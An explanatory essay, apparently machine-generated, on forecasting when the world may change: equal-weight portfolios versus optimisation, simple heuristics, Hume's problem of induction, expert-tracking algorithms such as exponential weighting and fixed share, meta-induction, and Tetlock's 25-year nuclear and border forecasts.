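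An optimising model for 25 assets needs estimates of 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 correlations. It uses these estimates as if they were exact, so small errors can have large effects. In a 2006 draft of the article, *1/N*, DeMiguel and colleagues give the example of two assets that both have an average return of 8 per cent, a volatility of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio splits the money equally between them. But if the investor estimates the first asset's average return at 9 per cent, the model puts 635 per cent of the money into that asset and bets 535 per cent against the other.

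An error of that size is not unusual. The difference between the two assets' yearly returns has a standard deviation of 20 × √(2 × 0.01), or about 2.8 points, so its ten-year average has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Two assets with the same expected return therefore have roughly a one in four chance of seeming to differ by at least a point. The investor who follows the model still has an expected return of 8 per cent, but with a volatility of 26 per cent instead of 20.

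DeMiguel and colleagues calculated how much data the standard optimising model would need to beat equal weighting. With parameters based on the American stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

A simplified version of the calculation shows where these numbers come from. Suppose the investor already knows all the variances and correlations, and estimates only the N average returns, from M months of data. Let S* be the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and Sₑ that of the equal-weight portfolio. If the investor can hold cash or borrow to adjust the risk, and values a portfolio by its average return minus a penalty proportional to its variance, the value of each portfolio is proportional to its squared Sharpe ratio. Errors in the estimated averages reduce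 the value of optimising by an amount proportional to N/M. Optimising is therefore better if S*² − N/M is greater than Sₑ², which means

M > N/(S*² − Sₑ²).

If S* is 0.15 and Sₑ is 0.12, the investor needs about 3,090 months for 25 assets and 6,170 for 50.

The formula keeps average returns, variances and correlations fixed for all 3,000 months, so it describes a strongly stationary world. Equal weighting does better there because the investor has too little data, the same problem that made it hard to tell a skilled fund manager from a lucky one. Average returns probably do change over 250 years, which would strengthen the case for equal weighting. But the rule's success is not evidence that returns are non-stationary, because we should expect it to succeed even if nothing changed.

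DeMiguel and colleagues propose equal weighting as a test that more complicated strategies should have to pass, not as a recommended strategy. They found that errors in estimating average returns hurt performance much more than errors in estimating correlations. The model with the best Sharpe ratios in their tests didn't use average returns. It minimized the portfolio's variance and did not allow bets against any asset. Even so, it was not significantly better than equal weighting in any of the seven datasets.

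Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the data that went into the models for test results that favour equal weighting. These tests usually estimate each asset's average return from the latest few years, which can give implausible forecasts, such as shares losing money because they have recently fallen. The three found that optimised portfolios usually did better than equal-weight ones when the averages came from longer periods. In 2025, Kritzman and colleagues objected that equal weighting treats everything we know about returns, risks and correlations as worthless.

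Their remedy depends on stability, since a 50-year average is useful only if returns from 50 years ago are still informative about returns today. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much data a fitted model needs and how far back that data can go. Neither assumes that markets have no regularities. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) shows that optimising benefits investors with even a modest ability to forecast returns. That is probably true, but an investor would need a long record to find out whether they have this ability.

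Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original tests with returns up to 2023, which include the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic. Again, no strategy beat equal weighting on every data set, though more strategies than before beat it on some. The results varied considerably between data sets. The standard optimising model, estimated from ten years of returns, had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.06 for a set of American industries, against 0.22 for equal weights, but 0.42 against 0.19 for a set of portfolios sorted by company size and other characteristics.

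Gelmini and Uberti also let the models use all the data available at each date, up to about 40 years in most of the sets. This reduced trading costs but didn't make any model reliably better than equal weights. The result counts somewhat against Kritzman and colleagues, though by the formula above, 40 years is still far too short for a large portfolio with a small advantage.

### Bias, variance and unstable worlds

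The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, one of the co-authors of the influenza study, has a general explanation for why ignoring data can help. Imagine fitting a model many times, each time to a different sample of data from the same source. Bias is the difference between the model's average prediction and the true value. Variance measures how much its predictions differ from sample to sample. The expected squared error of a forecast is

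bias² + variance + unavoidable noise.

A model with more parameters to estimate can usually describe the world more closely, which lowers its bias. But it also fits more of the noise in its sample, which raises its variance. A simple rule may be somewhat wrong on average and still have a smaller total error.

Suppose the true average returns of a group of shares typically differ from the group's average by 2 percentage points a year, and each share's yearly return has independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 points. An investor who assumes that all the shares have the same, known average return makes a typical squared error of 2² = 4 for each share. An investor who estimates each average from n years of data has no bias but a variance of 20²/n, so the estimates become more accurate than the assumption only after 100 years. This explains the success of equal weighting well, and again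 nothing changes over time.

The no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value, can do better than a forecast based on an out-of-date record because it has less bias, despite having more variance. Suppose the mean has jumped from 2 to 5 and the noise has a variance of 1. A forecast of 2 has a bias of 3 and almost no variance, while the latest value has no bias and a variance of 1. Equal weighting instead reduces variance, because it doesn't use the noisy record.

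Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest that the recency rule may have beaten Google Flu Trends partly because it has no parameters to estimate and therefore no variance. That is correct in the sense that the rule doesn't depend on a training sample, but the CDC's latest figure is noisy, and all of that noise carries over into the forecast. The researchers also suggest that the rule may have done better because it adapts quickly to a new virus. They acknowledge that they can't determine how much each explanation contributed, partly because Google kept the details of its algorithm secret.

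They combine the two explanations in what they call the unstable-world principle, which holds that complex methods work well in stable situations, while simple rules tend to work well when the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways. Complex programs have had their great successes in games with fixed rules, such as chess and Go, and in fairly stable tasks such as recognising faces. The principle also fits a review by William Sherden, who found that economists forecast government spending, which is very stable, better than simple rules did. Simple rules did better on interest rates, which are volatile, and the two were about equally accurate on economic growth.

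Other evidence is mixed. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review of 97 comparisons in which the errors of complex methods were on average 27 per cent larger than those of simple methods. But Castle points out that a highly complex method won a major forecasting competition that included many kinds of data. Researchers also mean different things by "simple". Always predicting a variable's long-run average is about as simple as a forecasting method can be, and it performed worst in the example of the jump from 2 to 5.

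### What a simple rule relies on

Forecasting no change doesn't require knowing when the mean will shift, but it works only if the mean then stays at its new level for a while. If a variable alternates between 2 and 5, every no-change forecast is off by 3, while a constant forecast of 3.5, the long-run average, is off by only 1.5.

We can say exactly how much persistence the rule needs if the variable has a constant long-run mean and variance. Let V be the variance and ρ the correlation between one value and the next. A forecast of the long-run mean has an expected squared error of V. The no-change forecast has an expected squared error of

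2V(1 − ρ),

which is smaller only if ρ is greater than one half. A weekly flu figure is usually close to the one before, so it can pass this test easily. If a fund's yearly returns vary independently around a fixed average, ρ is zero, and an investor who expects last year's return again will have twice the squared error of one who expects the average.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues would accept this. They argue in their theory of ecological rationality that we should judge any strategy, simple or complex, by how well it fits the structure of its environment. But that makes it harder to recommend heuristics when the environment isn't stationary, because to know that a rule fits, we have to know something about the environment that will still be true when we use the rule.

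People also tend to choose rules based on their past results. If they try enough rules, even simple ones, some will do well by luck, as some unskilled fund managers do.

Some rules contain past experience more directly. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe a rule, used by shops and airlines, which predicts that customers will buy again only if they have bought something in the last few months. Managers at an airline and a clothing company both set the limit at nine months. The rule misclassified 23 per cent of customers at the airline and 17 per cent at the clothing company, compared with 27 and 25 per cent for a statistical model. At an online music shop, the two methods did equally well. The managers presumably chose nine months because it suited the customers they knew. If the airline's customers start to fly only once a year, the rule will classify loyal customers as lost until somebody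 changes the limit.

Knowing how a process works can give us a reason to trust a rule beyond its past scores. Influenza passes from person to person, so the number of people who are ill this week affects how many can catch it next week. This is a reason to expect the latest report to be useful for forecasting even a new virus, but it doesn't give comparable support to the figure from a year ago. The argument assumes that the disease will keep spreading in the same way, which is safer than assuming that people will keep typing the same words into a search engine.

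Equal weighting has a different kind of structural support, because it limits the loss from any single mistake. An investor who divides their money equally among 25 shares loses 4 per cent of it if one company collapses. The investor with 635 per cent in one asset and a bet against the other loses everything if the first falls by 16 per cent while the second doesn't move. Neither calculation depends on past returns. Equal weighting offers no protection, however, if all 25 shares fall together.

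## Following rival forecasters when nothing is assumed to be stable

Experience is our reason for expecting that 25 companies won't all collapse together and that influenza will keep spreading from person to person. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies using experience to predict anything.

Suppose an adviser has been right on 80 of the past 100 evenings. The adviser could still be wrong every evening from now on, so we can't deduce future success from the record. Adding that good records have usually continued only gives us a larger record, and applying it to tomorrow assumes that what has usually happened will go on happening, which is what we were trying to show. Appealing to a general law, such as the uniformity of nature, has the same problem, because all our evidence for the law is also about the past.

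A circular defence is worthless because anybody can use one. A farmer who expects every good record to turn bad has nearly always been wrong, but by his own logic a long run of failures is a reason to expect success.

### Reichenbach's reply

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will work, but argued that it is still the best bet. He compared using it to operating on a dying patient when the operation is the only thing that might save them.

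Reichenbach's rule is to estimate the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency so far. If an adviser has been right on 80 of 100 evenings, the estimate is 80 per cent, and it changes as results come in. No method can find a limit if the frequency doesn't have one. But if the frequency has a limit p, then for any margin of error there is some evening after which the estimate stays within that margin of p. This follows from the definition of a limit and requires no assumption about the weather.

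We can't infer from the argument when the estimate will become accurate, because any finite record is compatible with any limit. An adviser could be right 80 per cent of the time for a million evenings and 50 per cent of the time from then on. The limit is 50 per cent, but after two million evenings the estimate is still 65 per cent.

The guarantee also doesn't single out Reichenbach's rule. Suppose we add 10/n to the frequency after n evenings. After 100 evenings this gives 90 per cent instead of 80, but the addition approaches zero as n grows, so the new rule has the same limit. Infinitely many rules share the guarantee, and whatever estimate we choose for tomorrow, at least one of them gives it.

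A correct limiting frequency can be nearly useless for prediction. If dry and wet days alternate, the frequency of dry days tends to 50 per cent, but someone who notices the alternation can predict every day correctly.

Reichenbach considered a clairvoyant who predicts the future without using induction. If the clairvoyant kept being right, he argued, we could discover this by induction from a record of the clairvoyant's predictions. We would then be applying induction to forecasters' records instead of directly to what they forecast, such as the weather.

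### Weighting advisers by their errors

*Forecasting Non-Stationary Processes, and Estimating Their Parameters* suggests aiming for low regret, a more modest goal than accuracy, when an adversary can reverse any trend. For example, a farmer with several advisers could try to do almost as well as the best of them, however good or bad that adviser is.

Exponential weighting achieves this as follows:

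1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
2. Each evening, average the advisers' forecasts in proportion to their weights, and use the average as the forecast.
3. The next day, give each adviser a loss between 0 and 1, and multiply that adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss). The number η is the learning rate.
4. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the farmer consults the neighbour, an almanac and the adviser with the weather station. Let η be about 0.69, so that each wrong forecast halves the weight of its source. The farmer's loss is the probability that the combined forecast gave to the wrong outcome.

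| Evening | Weights (adviser, neighbour, almanac) | Their forecasts | Farmer's probability of dry | Outcome | Farmer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | dry, dry, wet | 0.67 | dry | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1, 1, ½ | dry, wet, wet | 0.40 | wet | 0.40 |
| 3 | ½, 1, ½ | dry, wet, dry | 0.50 | wet | 0.50 |

The neighbour, who made no mistakes, now has two thirds of the total weight. The farmer has lost 1.23, the neighbour zero, and each of the others 2.

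Over a longer period, we can limit how far the farmer falls behind the best adviser. Let there be N advisers and T rounds. When the farmer has a large loss, advisers with a lot of weight must have done badly, so the total weight shrinks. Because losses lie between 0 and 1, its logarithm falls each round by at least η times the farmer's loss, minus η²/8. If the farmer's total loss is L, the total weight is therefore at most

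N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

after T rounds. But the total can't be smaller than the weight of the best single adviser, which is e^(−ηL*) if that adviser's total loss is L*. Putting the two together gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), and then it equals

√((T/2) ln N).

With 10 advisers and 1,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.14 and the farmer loses at most about 34 more than the best adviser. The extra loss per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. A farmer who doesn't know T in advance can lower the learning rate over time, but the guaranteed limit on the extra loss then roughly doubles, to 68.

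The derivation does not depend on how the weather behaves, so the limit of 34 holds even if an opponent who knows the farmer's method chooses every outcome. Freund, Haussler and colleagues likewise make no assumption about how outcomes arise when they analyze forecasters who predict a sequence of yes-or-no events.

The limit can be much lower for a different kind of loss. Suppose advisers give probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. According to Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), the extra loss is then at most ln N, however long the game lasts. With 10 advisers, this is about 2.3, because the combined forecast gives the whole sequence at least one tenth of the probability that the best adviser gave it. The same reasoning applied to the agent with a true hypothesis in its mixture.

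### What the guarantee leaves out

If every adviser is poor, the farmer will do poorly too. Suppose the best of the 10 is wrong on 480 of 1,000 evenings. The farmer's guaranteed total is then 514, worse than the 500 anyone gets by forecasting a 50 per cent chance every evening.

Some of the extra loss is unavoidable because the best adviser in hindsight may only have been lucky. If outcomes are fair coin flips and 10 advisers guess at random, the luckiest will be right about 524 times in 1,000 on average. Nobody can tell in advance who that will be, so any method will be right about 24 fewer times on average.

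Rare disasters weaken the guarantee. If losses can range from 0 to 100, the limit on the extra loss is also 100 times larger, or about 3,400 in the example. A limit that large offers no protection for a delivery robot that one accident can destroy.

The comparison also uses each adviser's losses from the actual history. This is harmless for weather forecasts because the rain doesn't depend on whom the farmer believes. But a manager whose strategy worked with $10 million might have done worse if everyone had followed it from the start. When following an adviser changes the adviser's results, a small extra loss doesn't show that the follower did nearly as well as possible.

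### When the best adviser changes

Keeping up with the best single adviser is a weak aim if nobody is best for long. The adviser with the weather station makes no errors in the first 60 evenings, while the neighbour makes about 18. After the station is moved, the adviser is wrong on half of all evenings and the neighbour on three in ten. The neighbour catches up by only 0.2 errors an evening, so exponential weighting keeps giving the adviser more weight for about 90 more evenings. Its guarantee still holds during this time, because the adviser still has the best total record.

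Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, use a more demanding comparison. They divide the record into segments and compare the forecaster with someone who followed the best adviser in each. Their fixed-share rule adds one step to exponential weighting. After each update, it takes a small fraction α of every adviser's weight and divides it equally among the others.

With two advisers and α = 0.01, the neighbour always keeps at least 1 per cent of the weight. If each error halves an adviser's weight, the neighbour needs to make about seven fewer errors than the other adviser to overcome odds of 99 to 1. If the neighbour averages 0.2 fewer errors an evening, that takes about 35 evenings, not 90.

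The guarantee weakens as the list of possible advisers grows. Each plan of the form "follow the neighbour until evening 300, then the almanac until evening 550", and so on, could be treated as a separate adviser with its own weight. With 10 original advisers, 1,000 rounds and four changes of adviser, there are about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ such plans. The formula for exponential weighting then limits the extra loss to about 133, compared with 34 when the best adviser never changes. Fixed share has a limit of about 136 if η and α are well chosen, and it stores only 10 weights.

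For some kinds of loss, including squared error, Herbster and Warmuth show that the extra loss grows only in proportion to k log N + k log(T/k), where k is the number of changes. In both cases, the bound on extra loss per round shrinks to zero only if changes become rarer as the record grows. If the best adviser keeps changing at the same rate, the bound stays above zero, much as with a gambler whose machines keep changing.

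### Tracking climate models

*Tracking Climate Models* (Monteleoni, Schmidt and colleagues, 2011) applied these ideas to 20 climate models from laboratories around the world. Climate scientists usually averaged the models' predictions. The researchers instead used Learn-α, a program that runs several copies of fixed share, each with a different α, and gives more weight to the copies that have done best. Nobody therefore has to specify in advance how often the best model changes.

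They first tested Learn-α on the global average temperature for each year from 1900 to 2008, measured relative to the 1951–1980 average. Its mean squared error was 0.0119, compared with 0.0132 for the average of the models' predictions and 0.0112 for the best single model, which nobody could have identified beforehand.

The improvement over simple averaging is small, with a typical error of 0.109 degrees instead of 0.115. The errors vary so much from year to year that each mean has a standard error of about 0.0014, roughly the size of the gap between the two means. The comparison is more reliable than this suggests because both methods use the same models and are tested on the same weather, but one century of data can't establish such a small difference very firmly.

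Monteleoni and colleagues got stronger results when they repeated the test with monthly temperatures in Africa, Europe and North America. Learn-α beat the average, a regression fitted to all past data, and even the best single model in each region. No model was best overall. One was the most accurate for yearly temperatures in North America but the least accurate for monthly ones. This is possible because monthly errors in opposite directions can cancel out over a year.

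A later paper, *Global Climate Model Tracking Using Geospatial Neighborhoods*, extends the method so that a model's performance in neighbouring regions affects how readily the program switches to it.

The researchers also simulated the period up to 2098 by treating one model's predictions as the truth and the others as advisers. Learn-α did better than the average in all four of the global simulations, but it was given each year's simulated temperature before predicting the next. Someone planning a sea wall today has to choose weights without knowing the temperatures of the 2080s.

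Monteleoni and colleagues came closer to that problem in a different test, in which they trained the program on the first part of the historical record and tested it on all the remaining years. It had smaller errors than regression for most choices of the dividing date. They attribute this to Learn-α giving more weight to recent years. If they are right, conditions changed slowly enough for recent years to remain a good guide.

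### Meta-induction as an answer to Hume

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks that results of this kind can solve Hume's problem. He set out the idea in a 2008 article and developed it in the book *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). He calls the method meta-induction because it applies induction to the success of forecasting methods.

The first is a mathematical theorem. In every possible world, however irregular, someone who weights the available methods by their past success will do almost as well in the long run as the best of them. We can therefore believe this without assuming that the future will resemble the past.

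The second step uses experience. Methods that project past regularities, such as those of science, have so far predicted better than guessing, astrology or expecting everything to reverse, so under meta-induction we should now give them most of the weight. Hume said that using a record to choose a method needed a justification, and the first step provides one.

Schurz avoids the worst weakness of Reichenbach's argument because the theorem limits the extra loss after any given number of rounds, not just in the infinite long run. The theorem also applies to clairvoyants if we can see their predictions.

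However, it establishes less than Hume's critics originally wanted. It gives us a reason to follow a policy, because no available rival can do much better for long. But it gives us no reason to believe that the best method so far will do well tomorrow, or even remain the best.

In 2010, the philosopher Eckhart Arnold objected that the theorem fails if there are infinitely many rival methods. A large finite number also shows the problem. Over 1,000 evenings there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of dry and wet. If each sequence has an adviser who predicts it, one adviser will be right every evening. The formula then limits the farmer's extra loss to about 589, which is useless because forecasting 50 per cent every evening loses only 500.

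Schurz replies that people can consult only a finite number of methods. Even if that number grows over time, the guaranteed upper bound on the extra loss per round still shrinks to zero, as long as the growth is slower than exponential.

Another way to meet Arnold's objection is to start with unequal weights. An infinite list of advisers can have weights that add up to 1, and the extra loss relative to an adviser with a starting weight of w is then at most

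ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8.

With the learning rate from the earlier example, this bound is about 119 over 1,000 rounds for an adviser who starts with a millionth of the total weight. The guarantee now covers every adviser on the list, but it is much stronger for those we favoured at the start. We can't use past results to decide which ones to favour, so a sceptic can ask what justifies the starting weights.

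The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg is more sympathetic. He argues in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2020) that Schurz comes remarkably close to success, with some qualifications. One is that the second step needs the factual premise that something we can call the scientific method of prediction exists and has done significantly better than its rivals. Schurz would accept this, because the premise is about the past and Hume didn't question our knowledge of the past. But somebody still has to identify the rival methods and compare their scores.

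Sterkenburg also points out that the argument justifies sticking with induction for now, not induction in general. If astrology began to predict better than science and kept doing so, meta-inductivists would eventually switch to it. Schurz can regard this as a strength, since a justification that held regardless of the results would be a dogma, but it means that scientific induction is justified only one stage at a time.

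In a companion paper, Sterkenburg argues that optimality relative to a fixed list of methods isn't enough, because people keep inventing new ones. A method that arrives in round 500 has no earlier forecasts to score. We can solve much of this problem with a standard device from the mathematics of expert advice, which is to pretend that the newcomer made the same forecasts as the farmer in the first 499 rounds. The two then have equal losses in those rounds, so the usual formula limits how far the farmer can fall behind the newcomer afterwards. If 10 advisers are present at the start and 10 more arrive later, the limit over 1,000 rounds is about 39 instead of 34. The device still offers no protection against methods that nobody has invented.

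### Agents that test promises

Exponential weighting requires the forecaster to know how well every adviser did in each round, including the advisers it ignored. This is easy to learn for forecasts but often impossible for decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes agents that learn only from the rewards they actually receive.

Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It can consult a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and states what reward will follow, which the paper calls its promise. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

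- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the hypothesis fails these tests, so that the total of rewards minus promises falls without limit.

The second condition prevents an agent from satisfying the first by estimating zero every time. If it did, a hypothesis that reliably promises and delivers 0.5 would keep outbidding it without ever failing a test. The agent must therefore raise its estimates to about 0.5, and the first condition requires it to earn that much.

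Oesterheld and colleagues use a puzzle to show why they don't compare what an agent earned with what its other options would have paid. The first option always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.5 a round and could regret not having earned 1, but it would get nothing if it took the second. An agent with perfect knowledge of its own choices would run into a contradiction, because the option it knew it would choose would always be worse than the other. The inductive agent tests the hypothesis that the second option pays 1, receives 0, and learns to take the certain 0.5 nearly every time.

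An agent could instead keep its regret low by choosing at random, if the environment couldn't predict the random choice. Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible to require this of a rational agent, since keeping regret low can mean earning less.

They also show how to build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis can bid up to its current wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that keep bidding more than they collect go broke. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so even one with a terrible record can eventually bid enough to be tested again.

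This construction works for any sequence of decisions and rewards. If the hypotheses are all programs that run within a certain time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time than that. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if an agent meets the conditions and always has an option it could efficiently identify as paying at least a certain amount, it will come to earn at least that amount on average. They prove the same for options whose payoffs look random to a program with limited computing power. For example, an agent that can't work out distant binary digits of π learns to value a bet on one of them at 0.5.

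All of these guarantees about reward hold only in the limit, so an agent could behave absurdly for the first trillion rounds and still meet both conditions. Learning in the auction can be very slow. In one example from the paper's proof, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. If an established hypothesis always bids 0.5, hypothesis number 100, with no other income, will need about 10²¹⁷¹ rounds to save enough to outbid it.

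A designer can speed this up by making the allowance larger. If it shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, hypothesis number 100 needs only about 6 million rounds. But the agent's total overestimation can be as large as the total allowance, which over the first 1,000 rounds averages about 0.01 a round with the smaller allowance and 0.10 with the larger one. So an agent that gives weak hypotheses more chances can also spend more time believing false promises.

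A long record can also protect a hypothesis after conditions change. Suppose a hypothesis promised 0.6 in each of 900 rounds and delivered 0.8, building up a wealth of 180. If its rewards then drop to 0.2, it loses 0.4 a round and can keep bidding 0.6 for about 450 more rounds. Another hypothesis that promised closer to 0.8 during the first 900 rounds would have outbid it and left it with less wealth. Without that competition, the auction gives too much weight to old results, as a lifetime average does.

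The theory also leaves out how a choice affects later decisions. Each agent aims for the highest reward in the current round, so it would learn to run the walking robot's motors so hard that they wear out.

When two such agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle on almost any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself. This includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The theorem shows that such outcomes are possible but does not predict which one a given pair will reach.

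### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

These methods all learn from repeated feedback. On questions about the distant future, the feedback may arrive too late to help, and there are few old long-range forecasts to use as a record. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that many of them are too imprecise to judge true or false. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody still reliably measures what it predicted.

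Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, report a rare exception. They asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely certain countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. They counted as experts those who had worked on the subject professionally: four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group for nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group for borders.

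Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. They also scored a rule that predicts no change in any country.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: no change | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: no change |
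|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The nuclear experts did better than the others at every time horizon. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the changes that happened and 9 per cent to those that didn't, compared with 52 and 13 per cent for the others. They even beat a rule based on how often changes actually happened, but not where. The border experts had no advantage over the others, although both groups beat the no-change rule.

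The evidence is thinner than the number of forecasts suggests. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan's tests alone account for five of the ten successes among the 126 combinations of country, starting year and time period. The significance tests in Tetlock and colleagues' paper treat those combinations as if they were separate pieces of evidence. The forecasters also had to work quickly, at about one country a minute, and their scale had no options between 0 and 10 per cent.

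Averaging the forecasts helped most for predictions 25 years ahead. At that range, a plain average did slightly better than a more sophisticated way of combining them, but the sophisticated method did better at 5 and 10 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters have useful private knowledge about the next decade, but that their disagreements about the more distant future are mostly noise.

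### From five years to fifty

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The nuclear experts' estimates averaged 5 per cent for 10 years and 11 per cent for 25, while the others' averaged 13 and 18 per cent. No such attack had happened by 2022, so the experts scored better.

This success is very weak evidence of who understood the risk. Twenty-five years without an attack are 0.89/0.82, or about 1.09, times as likely if the chance of an attack was 11 per cent as if it was 18 per cent. If there had been an attack in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse than the others, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions because it penalises forecasters far more heavily for giving a tiny probability to a disaster that happens.

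The experts' better record can't help us with the later periods either, because the two groups' forecasts for them were almost the same. The experts gave 29 per cent for 50 years and 40 per cent for 100, and the others gave 30 and 42 per cent.

The experts' answers did fit together better than the others'. If the risk per year is constant, a 5 per cent risk over ten years implies 12 per cent over 25 years and 40 per cent over 100, close to what the experts said. A 13 per cent risk over ten years implies 75 per cent over 100, far above the others' 42 per cent. Averages of many people's answers need not follow the formula exactly. But the risk may not stay constant for a century, and people who expected disarmament or better safeguards could give a lower figure for the later years without contradicting themselves.

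Tetlock and colleagues describe a dispute between sceptics, who think forecasting beyond a few years is futile, and optimists, who expect some subjects to be predictable. The optimists can point out that the group with an early lead in accuracy also lost accuracy more slowly. Errors about borders, where expertise gave no early advantage, grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. The sceptics can reply that this compares only two subjects during one fairly calm period of history.

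The researchers also fitted a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it to 100. On this projection, the nuclear experts would still easily beat a 50 per cent forecast after a century, while the border forecasters would stop beating it soon after 50 years. But the projection holds only if accuracy keeps declining in the same way. A 50 per cent forecast is also a low standard for events this rare, since the no-change rule beat it at every time horizon in the study.

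The no-change rule shows how misleading a short record can be. After five years, it scored as well as the experts on nuclear weapons, because only one of the 42 five-year questions on the 1988 and 1997 lists involved a change. After 25 years, its error was more than twice theirs.

Exponential weighting can't solve this problem because there is no time to adjust the weights. With 10 advisers and a single round, its limit on the extra loss is √(½ ln 10), or about 1.07, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. To rely on a five-year record for a question about the next 25 or 50 years, we need some reason to think the same knowledge matters for both.

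There is a plausible reason in the case of nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues think that much of what the experts knew may be captured by a few questions, such as whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is under threat, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions, military strikes or offers of help could persuade it to stop. In 1997, one forecaster used this kind of reasoning to pick out South Asia and North Korea, and expected North Korea to need another five to ten years. North Korea tested its first bomb nine years later. The same questions should remain useful as long as governments seek nuclear weapons for the same reasons and need the same rare materials to build them.
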